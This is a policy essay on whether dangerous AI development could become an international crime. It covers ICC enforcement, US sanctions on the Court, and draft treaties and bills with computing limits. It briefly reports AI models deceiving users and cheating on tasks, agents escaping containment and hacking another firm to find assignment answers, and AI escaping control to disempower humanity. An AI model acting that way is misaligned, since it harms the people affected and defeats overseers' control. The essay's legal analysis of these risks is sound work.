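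By the end of 2025 the Court had convicted nine people of core crimes, three of them that year. This excludes one person whose conviction the appeal judges overturned. The Court had also convicted several others of interfering with witnesses. Almost all of the nine were militia leaders or members of armed groups, and none had been a serving minister.

Few cases reach judgment, partly because the Court has no police and cannot try suspects in their absence. It can confirm charges against a fugitive, as it did with the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in 2025, but the trial has to wait until the suspect is in custody. The Court relies on its member states, which must arrest anyone on their territory who is wanted by the Court. States outside the Statute generally have no such duty.

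The cases of two Libyans show how much a suspect's surrender to the Court depends on the country he visits. Osama Elmasry Njeem and Khaled El Hishri both held senior posts in Tripoli's prisons, and the Court wanted both for crimes against detainees there. Italian police arrested Njeem in Turin in January 2025, but Italy released him within days and flew him home on a government aircraft. Germany arrested El Hishri that July and handed him over, and he appeared before the judges on 3 December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action.

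Tajikistan received Vladimir Putin on 9 October 2025 and did not arrest him. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Tajikistan’s failure to arrest Vladimir Putin undermines the fight against impunity* stresses that Tajikistan had a clear legal duty to do so. The Court criticised Tajikistan in March 2026, and eight months later Tajikistan gave notice that it was leaving the Court. Its judges can find that a state has not complied and refer the matter to the other members, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the case, but the Statute sets no penalty.

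Putin's visit also raises the question of immunity. Under customary law, a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister cannot be arrested or tried by another country's courts, and a defence minister may have the same protection. Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes that immunity before the Court, and the Court's appeal judges held in 2019 that this applies to leaders of non-members too. Governments asked to arrest such leaders often disagree with that ruling, so the minister is much easier to arrest once she has left office.

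Even then, her successors must be willing to surrender her. The Philippines sent Duterte to The Hague after his family had fallen out with his successor. Sudanese authorities have held Omar al-Bashir, the country's former ruler, since he lost power in 2019, but they have never surrendered him. The chemist and the trader have no personal immunity, and they have more reason to travel. If the judges keep a warrant secret, a cooperative state could arrest them at the airport when they land. Germany arrested El Hishri this way, on a sealed warrant.

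### American sanctions

Trump issued a sanctions order against the Court's officials in February 2025, after the Court had investigated American personnel in Afghanistan and issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Quell reported that Trump's administration had sanctioned a dozen staff by September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that it sanctioned Akane and a senior trial lawyer on 18 August.

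The sanctions freeze a person's American assets and cut them off from much of the banking system elsewhere, because almost all international banks have close ties to the United States (The Express Tribune, 2026). Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit card and her Google and Amazon accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that a Dutch bank cancelled the card of another judge, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, who blamed "over-compliance", meaning that firms do more than the sanctions require because they fear American fines. The judges say the sanctions will not change their rulings. According to Newsday, the sanctions have still hurt the Court's investigations, while the Court was also dealing with misconduct allegations against its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, whom it has since ousted.

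On 9 October 2026 the administration went further and sanctioned the Court as an institution. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that the measures block any assets the Court has under American jurisdiction and give American companies six months to end their business with it. The sanctions on services to the Court take effect on 7 April 2027. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". DW reports that the Court has been preparing for a break with American suppliers and has replaced Microsoft Office with a German open-source product. In June 2026 three of the Court's judges sued over the earlier sanctions, and in August four organisations, including Human Rights Watch, filed another suit.

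A weapons case would probably suffer more than a massacre case. Investigators of a massacre can interview survivors, but proving what a plant was making and who supplied it would require bank transfers, satellite images, company emails and probably intelligence reports. American firms and agencies hold much of this evidence.

Washington wants the Court to try only nationals of member states. That would put the minister, the chemist and the trader out of reach if they are nationals of non-member states, wherever they acted. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that members have no concrete plan to amend the Statute this way, but that several diplomats said privately that the Court's power over sitting leaders of non-members could be "clarified".

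### Whether the Court changes what governments do

A new offence might be worth having even if trials were rare, provided the risk of one deterred people. The best evidence on this concerns the deliberate killing of civilians. In a 2016 study in *International Organization*, Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons used yearly data for 1989 to 2011 on such killings by governments and rebel groups in countries with a history of civil war. They compared countries that had joined the Court with countries that had not, allowing for other differences between them. Governments that had joined killed fewer civilians. Among rebels, they found an effect mainly on groups that wanted to be seen as legitimate.

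Jo and Simmons think part of the effect comes from fear of prison and part from the condemnation and lost support that an investigation brings. In a 2018 study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Benjamin Appel similarly found that leaders whose states had ratified the Statute committed fewer human rights abuses than leaders whose states had not.

Governments choose whether to join the Court, so members might have behaved better even without joining. Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found in 2013 that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to ratify, while undemocratic states with weak courts and a violent past tended to stay away. Appel used several statistical methods to address this problem, and Jo and Simmons made the comparison fairer by looking only at countries that had experienced civil war. No method removes the problem entirely, but the two studies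 together make some restraining effect on governments more likely than not.

There are good reasons to doubt that this deterrent effect would extend to weapons programmes. A secret laboratory may stay hidden for decades, whereas a massacre leaves bodies and witnesses, and punishment deters less when detection is unlikely. A government that thinks a bomb will save it from invasion will also accept a remote risk of trial, particularly if the bomb makes its leaders harder to arrest. Chapman and Chaudoin's finding is a bigger problem for weapons programmes than for atrocities, because nearly all the governments in the table above have not joined the Court.

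Researchers would find it hard to test the question even after the offence existed. They can count killings in dozens of countries every year, but there have been only a few dozen weapons programmes in all, and any list of them omits those that stayed secret.

Iran offers a rough comparison. Within five months of the ambush that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, its leading nuclear weapons scientist, the country was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than ever before. A programme that kept its staff after that killing would probably lose few to the threat of a warrant. But those scientists worked for a state that guarded them and called them martyrs when they died. If the offence deterred anyone, it would most likely be foreign traders, who sell for profit, lack that loyalty, and need to travel and use banks.

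## Defining dangerous AI development as an international crime

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems resemble the arms trader more than the minister or her chemist. Most are private, they sell for profit, and their executives travel and use banks. But the harm their critics fear, like the harm from the shells in the bunker, has not happened yet.

The critics fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at every mental task. Developers train today's AI models by running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody can therefore give a model a particular set of goals, and that a model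 much more capable than people could permanently disempower or kill them. They would ban dangerous AI development, meaning very large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence.

### An executive who accepts the risk

Suppose the head of an AI company reads an internal estimate that the next model has a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control and killing most of humanity. He orders the training anyway, because he thinks a rival will otherwise build such a model first.

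A person who oversees a dangerous AI training run at a company, without a war or invasion and without intending to destroy any group, does not commit war crimes, aggression or genocide. Crimes against humanity come closest, because people can commit them in peacetime and on behalf of an organisation as well as a state. But the Rome Statute defines an attack on civilians as a course of conduct involving many acts such as murder or extermination, in line with a policy to commit that attack. The Elements of Crimes also require the organisation to actively promote or encourage the attack. The training run itself kills nobody, and even if the model later escaped and killed thousands of people, the company's policy would have been to build a product.

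The charge would also fail on the mental element. The executive does not mean to kill anyone, and the Court's judges have interpreted the knowledge required by Article 30 as virtual certainty. A 10% chance of causing deaths is far below that, and a 90% chance would probably fall short too. The Statute therefore covers a soldier who shells a house knowing that the family inside will die, but not an executive who risks billions of lives.

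Most legal writing on AI, including Coco's work on software suppliers, deals with crimes that people commit with AI, such as an army's use of faulty targeting software, rather than with the building of AI. According to an article in Just Security, developers are hard to convict even when someone commits a crime with their AI, because prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or intent, and the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields the people who made it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that British law should impose strict liability, meaning conviction without proof of intent or carelessness, on developers whose AI agents (programs that act on their own) put whole societies at risk. The proposal is modeled on the law on companies that let dangerous chemicals into waterways. Strict liability would be a poor basis for an international prison sentence, although it is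 defensible for fining a polluter.

### Proposals for an international offence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The draft treaty's main obligations fall on states, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties may not develop superintelligence and must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and an international agency would monitor compliance. Parties must also pass laws to punish people who carry out banned research, with penalties severe enough to deter them, but national parliaments would set those penalties.

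The proposal for an international crime appears only in a note on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site. The drafters suggest that parties might widen crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth", ASI being artificial superintelligence. They offer this as an idea for diplomats to explore and say they are not well versed in international law. The offence would be hard to apply. If "at the expense of" means that the researcher must want to harm people, it would cover almost nobody, since developers generally say they want to benefit humanity. If it means only that the work endangers people, the prosecutor has to prove the danger. The word "researcher" is also a poor fit for executives. Because crimes against humanity require an attack, a separate article would be cleaner, as it would be for weapons-making.

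*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention on omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, as a crime distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. The paper calls the convention urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could let many states or private groups cause human extinction. The convention would clearly cover a cult that tried to build an AI to kill everyone, but not an executive who develops dangerous AI while hoping that everyone survives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the paper was announced, suggested adding a "manslaughter-like" version for people who run a high risk of destroying humanity, but thought that governments should first criminalise a nuclear first strike, which they have not done.

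Postericide fits the executive's conduct better. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction she means that a process is under way that would wipe out humanity if it continued. The offence consists of starting or worsening such a process, even if nobody has died. On her account, a person is reckless if he knows that the danger is impermissible and goes ahead. The executive has read the estimate, which would help a prosecutor prove recklessness.

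Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist, wrote mainly about climate change. Her two examples are a president who wrecks the Paris climate agreement and a company that cools the planet artificially and then goes bankrupt, so that temperatures jump. She lists AI among the possible catastrophes, but in a group with far less evidence or reliable theory behind it. The weaker evidence matters because she relies on a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, which allows people to ignore exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive and prevention is affordable, as long as they understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up. Global warming meets this test. Scher and colleagues point to AI models that already deceive users and cheat on tasks, but they also write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The executive's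 lawyers could therefore use the test McKinnon relies on to argue that AI does not yet qualify.

McKinnon also has to explain why a danger to everyone belongs in international criminal law. The philosopher Larry May holds that an international crime must harm people because of the group they belong to, such as a religious minority, and a threat to all of humanity singles out no group. McKinnon rejects this requirement in favor of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough. She argues that near extinction would destroy the security on which all those rights depend. Her position seems right, since threatening more people should not make a crime less international.

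In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce (2025), a researcher at the Australian National University, proposes adopting some of the Court's rules without using its jurisdiction. He argues that weapons inspectorates are an incomplete model because private companies do most AI development, whereas the Court already applies international law to private persons. He would copy complementarity, so that national authorities act first, and the Rome Statute's rules on cooperation, because a project's chips, staff and headquarters may be in different countries. He also worries that a company could do the forbidden work in one country and sell the product in another.

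The Court's rules on cooperation would be useful to any AI treaty, even though states often ignore them when the Court asks for an arrest. Complementarity is of little use unless the international body can also punish. Pearce thinks giving an international criminal court power over AI development is politically unlikely, and would settle for company penalties like those in the European Union's AI Act, which run to €35 million.

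### Two national bills

Two 2026 bills come closer to usable definitions. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote for the British parliament, would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally, to help others do so, or to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of either. A defendant could not plead that he meant to cure diseases, that his company followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of other research.

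"Reckless disregard" is wider than McKinnon's recklessness because it covers a person who failed to give the risk due consideration when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have considered it. An engineer who never thought about superintelligence could in principle face a life sentence. The bill also presumes a substantial risk if someone's work is materially connected with a real improvement in certain AI skills, including breaking into computer systems without human direction. A company that trains a model to test its customers' defences might trigger that presumption. Unlike the penal laws that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, the bill does not apply to citizens who do all the work abroad.

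Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would punish attempts to violate the ban with up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One of the bill's definitions of superintelligence is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is broad enough that, by late 2026, a prosecutor could argue that it covers products already on sale.

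| Proposal | Conduct | Mental element | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note to MIRI's draft treaty | Seeking to develop superintelligence | Deliberate, "at the expense of the people of Earth" | None given |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intent | None given |
| Postericide | Starting or worsening a process that threatens near extinction | Intent or recklessness | None given |
| British bill | Developing superintelligence or helping others to | Intent or "reckless disregard" | Life |
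| American bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None given in the sponsors' summary | 20 years |

### The talks on crimes against humanity

Governments are already discussing how to define crimes against humanity as they prepare to negotiate a planned convention on these crimes. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention*, a preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in April 2027, and governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments. According to REDRESS's *A Promising Start*, the January session covered the scope of the treaty and the definitions of the crimes.

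ABILA, the American branch of the International Law Association, hopes the text will still be relevant in "thirty, fifty, or even one hundred years". Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment* (2025) also calls for an instrument that anticipates the future. There are also campaigns for new crimes. David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, told Shinge (2026), in *When a state decides it can’t win, it begins to punish civilians*, that he has proposed a crime of "mass destruction", which would cover deliberate large-scale attacks on civilian infrastructure but would still require destruction.

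An AI clause would be a much larger step than the amendments that International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026) singles out, which concern joint action by states to prevent crimes against humanity and a body to monitor the treaty. The International Law Commission took its draft definition from the Rome Statute, including the requirement of an attack on civilians. To cover a training run, a sponsor would have to persuade governments to drop that requirement, which is the core of the crime. The draft lets each state use a broader definition in its own law, so a parliament could add dangerous AI development, but other parties would have no duty to extradite anyone for that added crime.

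### What a prosecutor could prove with a computing limit

The offences in the table depend on what an AI system could do or what its maker intended. MIRI's draft treaty also sets numerical limits that a court could apply. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any later round of training on an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance notice and the agency's approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

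Suppose an engineer keeps 16 H100s in a rented office, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10^16 for all 16. At full speed they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 73 days to reach 10^23, and a little over a week to reach 10^22. Real clusters never run at full speed for long, so the true times would be longer. The cluster limit therefore makes the training limit hard to break in secret, because anyone who wants to train faster needs more chips than the treaty allows outside a monitored building.

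Suppose the executive runs 1,000 of these chips for 20 days in an undeclared warehouse. At full speed they perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations, well over the limit. If they are busy only half the time, they perform about 8.6 × 10^23, which is under it. The prosecutor therefore needs logs or electricity records showing how hard the chips worked to convict him of the banned training run, but she only needs to count the chips to convict him over the warehouse. She does not have to show in either case that the model was dangerous or that he wanted superintelligence. The warehouse offence is much like Kellman's offence of handling weapons materials without declaring them.

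The draft treaty goes further and says that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This is reasonable as a rule between governments because it stops a state from excusing a secret project as harmless. In a criminal trial, it would conflict with Article 67 of the Rome Statute, as would a rebuttable version of Kellman's presumption.

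A fixed limit is also a rather crude way to separate safe from dangerous work. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Repeating either run under the treaty would exceed the limit several times over, though neither model has caused a catastrophe. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after three years a run just under the limit would match one of nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than either model used. A developer might also split the work into several later rounds of training, each just below 10^23 FLOP, unless the offence is defined by their total.

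MIRI also proposes banning research into better training methods and letting the agency change the limits. Both create problems for a criminal court. Under a research ban, the court would again have to separate research from development, and the only evidence may be ideas and small experiments rather than precursors or reactors. The treaty's inspectors would interview researchers and could monitor where they work and travel. The agency's head could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, but a developer can be imprisoned only for breaking a rule they could have known about. The offence would therefore have to apply only after the new limit was published and give people time to stop training runs already under way.

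### Objections

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while the majority put the chance lower. InternetUA's *До 20 років в'язниці за суперінтелект* (2026) quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen's objection to the American bill, that bans should not rest only on assumptions about future risks. Scher and colleagues reply that governments regulate nuclear power against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. That is a good argument for regulation but a weaker one for a criminal charge. If the offence requires proof of a real danger, the defence will call eminent scientists who doubt it, and reasonable doubt will be easy to find. A computing limit avoids this problem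 by leaving the scientific dispute to the diplomats who set the limit.

Weapons crimes have also grown out of earlier bans. The Geneva Protocol preceded the Rome Statute's clause on gas by 73 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention preceded the 2017 amendment by 45. No treaty bans superintelligence, but states do not always ban something before making it a crime. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defined a crime that no earlier treaty had named, and the landmine treaty combined a new ban with a duty to punish people who break it. An AI treaty could do the same. The lack of an earlier ban is a stronger objection to a proposal to go straight to the Court, since the judges would then be enforcing a standard that governments had never accepted for themselves.

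Vague terms are a more serious problem. Experts in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* insist that a new international crime must be specific enough to satisfy the principle of legality, with a clear threshold of gravity. No draft so far defines "superintelligence" in a way that meets that standard. MIRI defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the British bill as AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising the army, the police or the government. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets either definition. A court could apply the word only if the offence also listed banned activities, such as training above a limit or hiding a cluster.

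The effect on research depends on which part of the ban the offence enforces. Under MIRI's draft, scientists could train models below 10^22 FLOP without permission, which would allow a good deal of university work, and the agency could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and safety testing. The research ban is harder to defend, because it would restrict what people may study and publish. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants stricter regulation of AI, similarly told InternetUA's readers that he thinks the American bill's permanent, one-sided ban on all research into superhuman AI goes too far. Biologists accept limits on work with dangerous germs, but those limits mostly concern materials and purposes. Punishing someone for discovering a better algorithm is closer to punishing a chemist for calculations on paper, which even Kellman's offence would not do.

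The last difficulty is that the executive would go to prison for a risk that never materialised. McKinnon compares postericide with drunk driving, where the police need to show only that the driver was over the limit, not that he nearly hit anyone. The Rome Statute already punishes experiments that seriously endanger prisoners' health, even if the prisoners survive, so McKinnon slightly overstates the case when she says that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment. Her analogy faces a stronger objection. Legislators set the alcohol limit using evidence of how often drinkers kill people, but there is no such evidence for the 10^24 FLOP threshold, and MIRI calls its numbers guesses.

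This suggests that crossing the limit should not by itself be an international crime. National courts could try it as a breach of regulations, with fines and modest sentences. The more serious international offence would require proof that the accused exceeded the limit, hid the work from inspectors, and knew of a specific warning that it could lead to a loss of control. The executive's copy of the internal estimate would then be the most important evidence. McKinnon herself fears that a new crime would drive people to hide such work, and this one would also tempt companies to stop writing estimates down. The British bill tries to counter that temptation by reducing liability for people who report their own accidents or give evidence against others, and an international offence would need a similar provision.

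## Whether an AI offence could be adopted and enforced

An executive who orders a training run despite his own company's warning commits no crime in the countries where the leading developers work. The European Union may be able to fine his company, while the American government can rely on little more than the company's promises. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has offered to limit training.

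### What binds AI developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

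These fines fall on companies and carry no prison sentences. The Act also leaves developers free to train such models. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and MIRI would ban training at a tenth of that scale. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not apply to a dangerous model that its developer never releases.

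In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. In December they agreed on a schedule, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and a company that misses the dates breaks no law. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

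President Trump has generally resisted binding rules on AI. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" before he met Xi Jinping in September. But the Department of Justice can prosecute only what Congress has made a crime. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the hack, which the company can deny.

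The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would change this, with sentences of up to 20 years, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Democrats won the November elections, so a new version may do better in 2027, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In Britain, a campaign group, not the government, wrote the bill that would impose life sentences.

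### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

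Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that he said the same day he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. Three days earlier, his government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

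### How AI differs from weapons

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban on states | Yes, for almost all states | Yes, for all but five parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | None |
| Who does the work | Mostly governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Leading states in the Court | Few or none | Britain and France | Neither the United States nor China |
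| What outsiders can detect | Chemical plants fairly well, germ laboratories poorly | Uranium and plutonium fairly well | Large data centres fairly well, algorithms poorly |
| Whether the Court can try a company | No | No | No |

Private ownership makes dangerous AI development easier to prosecute in one respect. Pakistan would have exposed its own secret programme by trying Abdul Qadeer Khan, whereas a government can try the executive of a private AI company without doing so. But governments also treat AI companies as national assets. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who thinks this way has a reason to shield the company's executive from prosecution.

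The developers' locations are a serious obstacle to any role for the Court. All six companies in the accord are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, and neither country has joined the Rome Statute. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some important work does take place in member states, since Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris. The Court could also try a British or French citizen for work done in California, but only if that person's country had accepted the new crime. A country that accepted it would expose its own researchers to trial while the leading companies remained outside the Court's jurisdiction.

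A prosecutor would have better physical evidence against an AI company than against a germ laboratory. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and investigators could follow sales records and look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity. Most of these chips come through a short supply chain, in which Nvidia designs them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands is a State Party, and its courts have already imprisoned a man for supplying chemicals to Iraq. If it made supplying a banned AI project a crime, its prosecutors would have jurisdiction over at least one supplier, though ASML's machines also make chips for many other purposes.

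Algorithms are much harder to police. A researcher can memorize a better training method and carry it across a border, and MIRI accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Its draft treaty therefore concentrates on chips, which works only while dangerous models need a great many chips. If better methods let a developer train such a model on hardware that a university could afford, a prosecutor would find that hardware almost as hard to detect as a few fermenters.

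The Court's inability to try companies also matters more for AI than it did for the trader, whose firm was little more than himself. If police arrest an AI company's chief executive, the company still has its chips, staff and finished model, and the board can appoint a replacement. The American bill addresses this with what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Their summary does not define the term, but it normally means dissolving the company. A treaty that relies on national courts could require similar penalties, but an amendment to the Rome Statute could do so only if it also changed Article 25.

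### No agreed measure of what to forbid

Legislators and campaigners who want limits on AI have not agreed on what to measure. The European Union and MIRI both count computing operations but set different thresholds, while the American and British bills look at what a system could do.

If an offence depends on what an AI system can do, small differences in wording matter a great deal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes a ban on AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, whereas Cappelletti describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Both descriptions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. An executive whose model equalled skilled people but could not disempower humanity would break the law under the first wording but not the second.

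A criminal court would find a computing limit easier to apply than a limit on a model's abilities. An executive can calculate in advance how many FLOP a training run will take from the number of chips and how long they will run, but he can only forecast what the model will be able to do. He might therefore cross a limit on abilities without knowing it, though an offence could address this by requiring him to test the model during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

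MIRI would connect the two approaches by letting the treaty's technical body test new models and use the results to update the computing limits. But either the United States or China could veto a lasting change, so the limits might lag behind the test results.

Chemical weapons negotiators also struggled to agree on a definition, and needed more than a decade in Geneva to produce the one that 193 states now accept. The United States and China have hardly begun this work for AI, since Trump and Xi did not discuss what their minimum guardrails would mean.

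### The usual order of steps

International crimes of this kind have usually begun with a ban that applies to states. Governments then promise to punish the conduct under domestic law, and sometimes accept a duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. An international court gains jurisdiction last, if at all.

| Step | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Torture | Dangerous AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
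| Ban on states | Use 1925, making 1993 | Use 1925, making 1972 | 1966 | None |
| Duty to punish at home | 1993 | 2004, for private persons | 1984 | None; bills in some countries |
| Duty to prosecute or extradite | Mainly for transport, 2005 and 2010 | Mainly for transport, 2005 and 2010 | 1984 | None |
| International Criminal Court | Use only, 1998, disputed | Use only, 2017 | 1998, in war or as part of an attack on civilians | None |

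AI has not reached the first step. Biological weapons were further along even before the 1972 Convention banned making them. The Geneva Protocol already banned their use in war, and President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. No government with a leading AI industry has renounced superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that many AI companies openly aim to build it, and quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who in 2015 called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

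MIRI suggests a gradual route to a ban. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking chips within its own borders. They would next set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September belongs to the second stage, but they have announced neither a shared promise on infrastructure nor warnings about training runs.

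Governments can punish private people for making a weapon without first banning it for states, though the ban usually comes first. The nuclear terrorism convention does this for nuclear devices, and governments could write an AI treaty the same way. Such a treaty would be easier to adopt because no army would have to give anything up. But it would be a bad model for AI, since a system that escapes human control is just as dangerous if a defence ministry trained it.

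Time is the other difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If they are roughly right, an amendment to the Rome Statute on AI would come too late to matter, judging by how slowly the Court's members have ratified the one on biological weapons. National offences could come sooner, because far fewer countries have to act. A ban on making nerve gas has a gap wherever one of 193 states has no law against it, whereas laws in the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading AI developers for the first few years. After that, a company could move to a country without such a law, much as the Khan network used countries that had never thought they needed export laws.

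### Whether personal liability would help

Supporters of prison sentences can point out that few people are able to order a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. These people are easier to identify than the staff of a secret weapons programme, and they depend on investors, banks and chip suppliers, all of which avoid dealing with criminals. A fine would deter them less, because shareholders can bear a fine but not a prison sentence. Under the European rules for general-purpose models, a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion, which it could treat as a cost of reaching superintelligence first.

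A criminal ban that applied everywhere could also help executives who are afraid of the technology but more afraid of losing to a rival. Scher and colleagues write that Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Some employees seem to want such a rule. Cappelletti quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders bill, although its penalties could in principle apply to people like them.

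A duty to prosecute or extradite would address the loophole Pearce worries about, in which a company moves its work to a lenient country. Any member state the company's executives visited could then arrest them, provided the treaty let that state try foreigners for work done elsewhere. MIRI's draft relies instead on asset restrictions and visa bans, and as a last resort allows states to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence. If a private company owns the project and the local police are willing to act, arresting its executives is plainly better than bombing the facility.

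Critics reply that these proposals are politically impossible. Even Pearce does not expect states to give an international criminal court power over AI development, and the American sanctions on the Court make it even less likely. This objection is strong against amending the Rome Statute but weaker against national laws, which a country can pass without other countries' consent.

A ban could also move the work from companies into secret state programmes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons work, partly in institutes that looked civilian. Its scientists did not risk prosecution at home. An AI ban that punished only private developers might produce the same result, with the best researchers working for an army under classified contracts. The Soviet programme stayed hidden largely because the Convention had no inspectors,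 so an AI treaty would need a way of finding undeclared data centres whether or not it included criminal penalties. The drafters should still leave out any exemption for official duties, as the Harvard Sussex Program did.

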